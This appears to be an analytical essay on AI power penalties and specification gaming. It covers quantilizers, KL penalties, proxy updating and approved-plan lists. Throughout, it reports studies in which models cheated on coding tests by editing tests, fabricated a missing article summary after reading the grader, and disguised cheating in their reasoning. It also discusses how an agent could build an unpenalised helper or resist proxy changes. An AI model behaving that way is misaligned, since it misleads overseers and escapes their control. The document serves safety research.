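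Telling agents what not to do worked better than cutting off the internet. Ludwig and colleagues added an instruction that asked for an original solution, listed the forbidden sources, ruled out any other loophole, and warned that solutions obtained by breaking the rules would not count. Attempts fell to between 9% and 14% on the first benchmark and between 1% and 10% on a second. Most of the remaining attempts on the first benchmark relied on memory, which the instruction had forbidden, and very few used an unlisted route. The agents mostly respected the purpose of the restriction instead of looking for gaps in the list. This is good evidence against the nearest unblocked strategy argument for these agents, but weaker evidence about an agent guided only by a numerical score.

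Narrower restrictions gave mixed results. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told models not to use the specific exploit available in each setting. This nearly eliminated use of the exploit in a sales task but had less effect in the coding tasks, and they note that designers would seldom know every exploit in advance. Making the tests in *ImpossibleBench* read-only was particularly effective against Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by modifying tests, but models could still cheat in other ways.

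None of these agents was being trained while it looked for a way around the restriction. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) repeatedly patched loopholes during training, using 72 simulated systems of regulation. A model proposed strategies, and another model simulated their results and scored them. Each time the first model found a loophole, a new rule banned it, and any later strategy that broke the rule earned nothing. The model kept finding loopholes, and heavier penalties slowed the search without stopping it.

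For 32 of the simulations, the researchers took real regulations and removed amendments that had closed known loopholes. The trained model rediscovered 61% of those loopholes. An untrained copy found 54% when it wrote the same number of proposals in one pass, with no patches to work around. A model could therefore find most of these loopholes by drawing on what it already knew, which fits the evidence from broadcasters and banks that evasion often takes only a modest search.

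### Turner's argument about reward

Even an agent that cheats often may not be trying to maximize its score. In Turner's later view, reward strengthens whatever processes in a system led to the rewarded behavior, without necessarily making the system want reward. A shop agent trained on profit might come to want profit, or it might acquire shopkeeping habits or a concern for satisfied customers. If it never tried a particular trick during training, reward could not have strengthened it.

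Thorstad makes a related distinction between external optimization, which concerns the function that training rewards, and internal optimization, which concerns the function, if any, that the system itself learns to pursue. A simple reward can produce a system with complicated internal processes that do much more than maximize that reward.

Gui's interpretation of the coding results supports Turner. Gui treats the search for published answers as a shortcut that models learned in training environments that leaked those answers, not as a sign of intelligence. A learned habit would explain why the agents kept looking when there was nothing to find, and why different models used similar commands. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues report that Anthropic gave a similar explanation for Claude Sonnet 3.7's tendency to write code that fits only the tests, attributing it at least partly to training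 that had rewarded such code.

A system can exploit a measure without wanting reward for its own sake. In one run in the same study, Claude Sonnet 3.7 was asked to summarize several articles, but one was missing. It read the grading program, which checked only the format of each answer, and then made up a summary of the missing article. It used information about the scoring to get a high score, whatever it ultimately wanted.

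Maier and colleagues reply on more theoretical grounds that training never produces a system that exactly satisfies its objective, because the model can't represent every possible function, the data are limited and the training process doesn't find the best solution. This gap between the system and its objective adds to the gap between the objective and what the designers intended, and Goodhart's law applies to both together if optimization is strong enough. But Turner's argument casts doubt on whether the trained system optimizes anything that strongly. The experiments don't settle this, because a habit of looking for shortcuts and a deliberate search for the highest score would look the same in most of them.

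### Thorstad's critique of the power-seeking theorems

Thorstad argues in a 2026 paper that Turner and colleagues' theorems don't show that agents will pursue power far enough to permanently disempower humanity. For power penalties, this objection is mainly relevant to how much harm an agent could do through a channel the penalty doesn't count.

His next objection is to how the theorems count options. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that an agent can never leave, where it can only do things like count sheep. Because Dreamland has so many states, the theorems imply that most reward functions favor going there. If that is right, designers have an easy way to make agents harmless. If a sensible agent would instead treat all those states as much the same, then the number of states is also weak evidence about whether agents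 will avoid shutdown.

A defender can reply by considering a particular objective instead of counting. An agent scored on profit earns nothing in Dreamland, however many ways it can count sheep there, while money and influence raise its profit. This reply is enough for a power penalty, because the designers know R, but a defender who relies on it gives up the claim that the theorems cover most goals.

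Thorstad also doubts that rearranging an agent's rewards is evidence of how it is likely to turn out. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers describes a robber, but that doesn't mean he could easily have become one. Training likewise doesn't set an agent's values at random. As evidence that current models understand moral limits, he describes asking GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It said it would not infect everyone with tumors to speed up its research.

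This evidence is limited because a model's answers may not match its actions. One model that Hu and colleagues trained could identify certain methods as cheating, yet it described its own use of them as a way to prevent cheating. AISI saw models consider whether an action would be cheating and then take it. But cheating on a test is a minor offense, and Thorstad admits that he sometimes bends his own scruples. The experiments don't show that an agent would abandon its scruples altogether to gain great power.

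### Penalties in training and penalties in planning

Turner's argument matters more for some power penalties than for others. An agent can use the penalty when it plans, calculating R − λM for each plan it considers and picking the plan with the highest value. Designers can instead apply the penalty only during training, where it affects which behavior training strengthens, and release the system without it.

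In the shop example, persuasion scored 8 and honest shopkeeping 6 at λ = 1. A planning agent chooses persuasion the first time it compares the two. Training shifts a system toward persuasion more gradually. Suppose each round of training multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring plan over the lower-scoring one by 1.1 for every point of difference in score. If the system starts a thousand times less likely to try persuasion than honest shopkeeping, persuasion becomes the more likely choice after 37 rounds. If it starts a million times less likely, this takes 73 rounds. Raising λ doesn't slow the process, because the difference in score stays at two points.

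This calculation assumes that the system tries persuasion often enough for the results to affect training. A plan with a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in each run has about a 1% chance of appearing at least once in 10,000 runs. If it never appears, training can't strengthen it directly, and the system may never learn it.

The gap between a planning agent's measured and actual power therefore depends on every plan the agent can find while it works, including plans that become possible only after its release. For a trained system, the gap depends on what the system tried in training and how it generalizes from that. A system that learned to leave other businesses alone might reject persuasion even though M never counted persuasion, much as the agents in *Shortcutting the Fix* mostly respected the purpose of their instructions.

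Hu and colleagues trained models under five kinds of instruction, ranging from requests to cheat to prohibitions on cheating, and rewarded any code that passed an exploitable test. The prohibitions delayed and reduced cheating but didn't prevent it, and the models often hid or disguised it in their written reasoning. A power penalty based only on visible signs of influence could likewise teach a system to hide those signs.

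Another weakness of a penalty used only in training is that nothing calculates M after release. In an unfamiliar market, the shop agent might buy its rival and incur no penalty, even though M counts that channel. Designers who notice an open channel can add it to a planning agent's M immediately, but they would have to retrain an agent penalized only in training. Applying the penalty in both training and planning would penalize the purchase, but it would not close a channel that M omits, such as persuasion, which would still earn the higher score at both stages.

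## Limiting the search instead of improving the measure

The shop agent chooses persuasion because M omits it and because the agent always takes the plan with the highest score. Most repairs so far address the first cause. Designers could instead leave M imperfect and limit how hard the agent optimizes.

### Choosing at random from the better plans

In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed an agent called a quantilizer. It starts from a base distribution, which gives each plan's probability before any optimization. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which summarizes Taylor's work, suggests weighting plans by how likely a person would be to carry them out. The quantilizer ranks plans by score, keeps the top-scoring fraction q of the base, and picks one of those plans at random in proportion to its base probability. If q is 1, it imitates the base. As q shrinks toward zero, it comes closer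 to always picking the highest-scoring plan in the base.

Discarding the rest of the base multiplies a plan's probability by at most 1/q:

P(plan) ≤ (base probability of the plan) / q

Suppose plans that gain power the measure doesn't count make up 1 in 10,000 of the base distribution. A 1% quantilizer then picks such a plan at most 1 time in 100, however well those plans score. A maximizer would pick one every time if it scored best.

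The same factor limits average harm. A 10% quantilizer does at most 10 times as much harm on average as the base, and a 1% quantilizer at most 100 times. Taylor also showed that no other rule with this guarantee achieves a higher expected score. Designers who know only that ordinary plans do little harm on average can't rule out that all the harm comes from one rare plan, so a safe rule can't make any plan more than 1/q times as likely as before. A quantilizer achieves the highest expected score within that limit by making the top plans 1/q times as likely and dropping the rest.

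The drawback is that the agent rarely does anything people would almost never think of. If a brilliant and harmless plan has a one-in-a-billion chance under the base distribution, a 1% quantilizer has at most a one-in-ten-million chance of picking it.

### Which errors in the measure a quantilizer tolerates

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, splits what designers want into the score they wrote down and an implicit part they left out. For a power penalty, the implicit part is −λ times the agent's uncounted power. If M never overstates power, this part is never positive, and Taylor's guarantee becomes

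average intended score ≥ average written score − k/q

where k is λ times the average uncounted power of ordinary plans. With k at 0.02, a 1% quantilizer loses at most 2 points to uncounted power. A richer measure that halved k would halve this loss, or let the designers halve q without increasing it.

The guarantee is weaker if M sometimes overstates power. In that case k is only the net error, so overestimates for some ordinary plans can cancel out equally large underestimates for others. The quantilizer may then keep the underestimated plans and discard the overestimated ones. If overstatement can lower a plan's score by up to c points, the guarantee falls by a further (1/q − 1) × c, or 99c for a 1% quantilizer. Carey proves that if the error has no limit in either direction, only pure imitation has any guarantee.

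Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated environments, using recorded human play as the base. In one, the written score rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, while the designers wanted it to travel without falling. Ordinary optimizers exploited the written score in all three environments and scored badly on the true one. The quantilizers did better than the optimizers, but one clearly beat imitation only in the hopping task. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, even though the guarantee applied in one of them, a pinball game, and in no other environment. The quantilizers had to learn their base from a limited number of recordings, so they only approximated the rule in the theorem.

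The language model experiments add indirect evidence. Best-of-n sampling makes any answer at most n times as likely as before, so it satisfies the same bound as a quantilizer with q = 1/n. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, better proxies allowed a larger n, and so a smaller equivalent q, before the true score fell.

### Many decisions

A guarantee for one decision can be nearly useless for an agent that makes hundreds. In the following table, plans with uncounted power again make up 1 in 10,000 of the base, and all of them score better than any other plan.

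| Fraction q | Chance of such a plan in one decision | Chance of at least one in 500 independent decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (imitation) | 0.01% | 4.9% |
| 10% | 0.1% | 39% |
| 1% | 1% | 99.3% |
| 0.1% | 10% | Almost certain |

To keep the risk over 500 decisions below 10%, the designers would have to set q at about 47%, which leaves the agent little better than its base. If a richer M counted nine in ten of these plans heavily enough to push them out of the top group, the 1% quantilizer's risk over 500 decisions would fall from 99.3% to 39%. The same change might not help with a maximizer, because it would switch to one of the remaining plans.

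Treating the 500 decisions as one long plan restores the original bound but doesn't make it useful at small q. A plan drawn from the base distribution already has a 4.9% chance of including a bad decision, and the bound is a hundred times that, which is more than 100%.

Judging decisions separately can also miss harm that they cause together. Suppose a trading agent buys or sells one share each minute, and a computer elsewhere records purchases as 0 and sales as 1. After a million minutes, the computer runs the record as a program. If the base gives each option a 50% chance, a rule that lets the agent double the probability of each trade allows every possible sequence, including the code of a powerful subagent.

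### Whether a quantilizer would build a maximizer

An agent that aims only for a good enough result might build a maximizer to get it. MIRI replies that maximizing is not necessarily a good way to quantilize. If people would rarely hand a decision to a maximizer, the quantilizer will rarely do so either.

*Embedded Agency* is less optimistic. It points out that a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve its way of choosing when it improves itself or builds new agents. These positions are compatible. The objective gives the limit no value, so the limit survives only as far as plans for removing it are rare in the base. Such plans are probably rare in a base drawn from shopkeepers, but less so in one drawn from programmers, who launch software that optimizes all the time. Choosing one such plan is enough to lose the limit, because the bound doesn't apply to what the new system does afterward.

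A quantilizer still ranks plans by score, so power that helps with the task improves a plan's chance of being chosen. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) includes quantilization among the decision rules it analyzes.

### Penalties for straying from a base policy

When developers train language models by reinforcement learning, they commonly use a softer limit, a penalty for moving away from the original model's behavior. As Kwa and colleagues write it, the system maximizes

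average score − β × KL(policy ‖ base)

Here KL is the average, over the policy's own choices, of log(policy's probability / base probability), and β is the weight of the penalty. The solution multiplies each plan's base probability by e^(score/β) and rescales the results so they add up to 1.

In the shop example at λ = 1, persuasion scores 8 and honest shopkeeping scores 6. Suppose the base picks persuasion once in 10,000 decisions and honest shopkeeping otherwise. The trained agent picks persuasion 0.07% of the time at β = 1, 23% at β = 0.25 and almost always at β = 0.1. The penalty's protection depends on the size of the scores, unlike a quantilizer's bound. A high enough score can outweigh an action's rarity, however rare it is, which is why heavy-tailed errors defeat the penalty.

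The penalty also relies on the base being safe. In practice, the base is often a learned imitation of people the designers trust. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) shows that staying close to the imitation doesn't guarantee staying close to those people. If the people would never take some action but the imitation gives it a 1 in 1,000 chance, the imitation is still very accurate by the usual standard. An agent that always takes the action has infinite KL divergence from the people, but only log 1,000, or about 6.9, from the imitation. According to the paper, the limit on divergence has to be fairly tight, and designers can relax it only extremely slowly as they collect more data for the imitation.

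A tight limit makes an agent less useful. According to *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, an agent penalized for departing from a base policy can do better than one that optimizes a faulty proxy freely. But if neither the base policy nor the proxy is good enough, staying close to the base policy holds the agent back, and weakening the penalty with a smaller β lets it exploit the proxy again.

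An agent could gain by building a helper that isn't subject to the penalty. If the base starts a certain kind of helper once in 10,000 decisions, always starting one incurs a penalty of β × log 10,000, or about 9.2 points at β = 1. This penalty applies once and doesn't cover anything the helper does later. Over enough time, the helper's contribution to the task could easily outweigh it.

Designers can combine this limit with a better measure. *IR³* (2026) proposes separating a learned reward into a clean part and a part that rewards exploitation. One of its methods optimizes only the clean part, with a penalty for moving away from the original system. Another sets a ceiling on the exploitative part and raises the penalty whenever the system exceeds it. A similar ceiling on power would work only on channels that the designers had identified.

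### A little optimization with little information

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) use the same kind of penalty to prove a more hopeful result than their lower bounds on information, which they call Goldilocks' Law. The optimization pressure is 1/β, and the base is an even mix of the best policies that a designer with no information could choose. They prove in Theorem 3 that for any positive amount of information, there is a proxy containing at most that amount, and a level of pressure, with which the agent outperforms the base on average. The theorem requires finitely many policies and outcomes, and some chance that the policies in the base differ in true value.

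The proof uses a proxy equal to a small multiple of the true reward plus random noise. At zero pressure, the agent follows the base. As pressure starts to increase, true value rises at a rate proportional to how much the policies in the base differ in true value. The noise doesn't affect this initial rate because it is unrelated to the true reward.

The theorem therefore guarantees only that some proxy and some amount of pressure work, and the gain may be tiny. A power penalty also consistently misses the same channels, so its errors are not random noise. But the first step of the proof shows that, for any proxy, a little pressure helps if written and intended scores tend to rise together across the base. Suppose the shop agent's base consists of 60% honest shopkeeping, 39% buying the rival and 1% persuasion. At λ = 1, the intended scores are 6, 4 and 3.

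| Pressure (1/β) | Chance of persuasion | Average written score | Average intended score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 5.24 | 5.19 |
| 0.8 | 7% | 5.92 | 5.58 |
| 2 | 47% | 6.93 | 4.57 |
| 4 | 98% | 7.96 | 3.06 |

At first, pressure mainly moves the agent from buying the rival to honest shopkeeping, which M scores correctly. Beyond about 0.8, the shift to persuasion does more harm than the shift to shopkeeping does good. The written score keeps rising throughout, so designers who see only that score can't tell when to stop.

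If M counted a tenth of persuasion's missing power, the peak would rise from 5.58 to 5.66 and come at a pressure of about 1. If M counted half of it, honest shopkeeping would have the highest written score, and the average intended score would approach 6 as pressure increased. Without a better measure, designers have to give up most of what a capable agent could offer. Marklund and colleagues call reducing risk without that sacrifice an important open problem.

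### Soft choice without a base

Heitzig and Potham limit their human-power agent differently. Every action has a negative long-term value Q, and the agent picks each action with probability proportional to

(−Q)^(−b)

where a larger b brings the agent closer to always choosing the best action. Besides guarding against gaps in the metric, this lets the agent explore.

At b = 5, the setting used in the gridworld, an action with a value of −1 is 32 times as likely as one with a value of −2. An agent choosing between these two therefore picks the worse one about 3% of the time. Over 100 such decisions, it has a 95% chance of doing so at least once, which is a real drawback if the worse action is dangerous.

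The rule gives less protection against a faulty measure than quantilization does, because it ignores how unusual an action is. Suppose an action that gains power the measure doesn't count has a value of −1, and the best ordinary action has a value of −1.1. The agent picks the first 62% of the time, even if no person would have thought of it. The robot in the 2025 gridworld test used this rule and still did useful work, but it never faced a high-scoring action whose harm the measure didn't count.

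The agent also has an incentive to remove the limit. It computes long-term value assuming it will keep choosing softly, so its estimate accounts for its own future mistakes. Replacing itself with a system that always picks the best action would raise that estimate, as long as it predicts that the system would pursue the same metric. A richer metric would make full maximization less dangerous but wouldn't remove this incentive.

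### Updating the objective

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model of incomplete proxies, the damage comes late, so people might prevent it by changing the proxy in time. In the paper, people look at the world at regular intervals and then keep the proxy, replace it or switch the robot off.

This isn't enough if the robot can be wasteful. It might raise a mentioned attribute slightly while greatly lowering an unmentioned one, so people can only be sure to avoid a loss by switching it off immediately, which gains them nothing. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient robot, which lowers unmentioned attributes only to free resources for mentioned ones.

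They define an attribute's sensitivity as the extra utility from a small increase divided by the extra resources it takes. If people include the J most sensitive attributes in the proxy and value them correctly, every efficient gain in the proxy also raises utility, as long as the world stays close enough to its present state. People can then check which attributes are most sensitive and update the proxy before the robot moves the world outside the range where this holds.

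In the recommendation example, an attribute's sensitivity is 1 divided by twice its level, so scarce attributes matter most. Revenue and engagement start at 2 each, with a sensitivity of 0.25, while diversity and well-being start at 6, with a sensitivity of about 0.08. The designers' proxy, which includes only revenue and engagement, is therefore right at first. Once all four attributes reach 5, their sensitivities are equal and total utility peaks at 20. People should stop the robot there, before utility falls to 14.1.

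The method requires people to see every attribute that matters, including those they can't put into the proxy. The robot must also change the world slowly enough for them to react, which limits how much a fast agent can do. With a power penalty, people might notice that a supplier has come to depend on the shop agent and add that dependence to M, but they would be less likely to notice that their own opinions had shifted.

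The robot must also let people change its proxy, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe preserving this interaction as key. Their model assumes that the robot accepts each new proxy. A robot that aimed only to maximize its current proxy would have a reason to resist, because stopping at the point that is best for people leaves its proxy score at 10 when it could reach 14.1.

Updating works better when the proxy includes more attributes, because with J attributes the guaranteed improvement can continue until the J + 1 most sensitive attributes are equally sensitive. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that updating can reach the best possible state when combined with their ideal remedy, a robot that holds every unmentioned attribute constant. In that version, the proxy at each step contains the most and least sensitive attributes, so the robot shifts resources from where they matter least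 to where they matter most.

### Permitting listed strategies

Arbital's article on the nearest unblocked strategy suggests letting an AI use only strategies that people have approved, along with cautious generalizations from them, rather than anything that a list doesn't forbid. Designers who forget to approve a strategy only lose a useful option, whereas a gap in a list of prohibitions leaves the AI free to use a strategy they should have forbidden.

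This assumes that the descriptions of permitted strategies don't also cover dangerous ones. "Negotiate with suppliers" could cover both an honest discussion of prices and a campaign to make a supplier dependent. A cautious system would approve only negotiations that closely resembled the examples people had checked, and would refuse or ask about the rest. Permitted actions can also be dangerous in combination. For example, the trading agent could write a program using only ordinary purchases and sales of shares.

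Limiting the search can make an agent much less useful, because people often want a capable agent so that it will find strategies they haven't thought of. Each request for approval also takes someone's time, and people who face hundreds of requests may stop reading them carefully.

An agent that maximizes its score would still gain by getting around a list of approved plans, since the best possible plan is seldom on it. A restriction outside the agent, such as a computer that accepts only certain commands, doesn't depend on the agent choosing to comply. It can still fail if a permitted command lets the agent change the restriction or start a program that the restriction doesn't cover.

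A short list of approved plans would make it much easier to build a good power measure. Designers can't check M against every plan available to an agent with an internet connection, but they could examine each of 200 approved plans, including its effects on other people, and correct M wherever it was too low. Skalse and colleagues' results also imply that an inexact measure can be both useful and safe on a finite set of policies. The designers would have to repeat the check whenever they extended the list, and there would soon be too many combinations of plans to examine, since 200 plans form 19,900 pairs.
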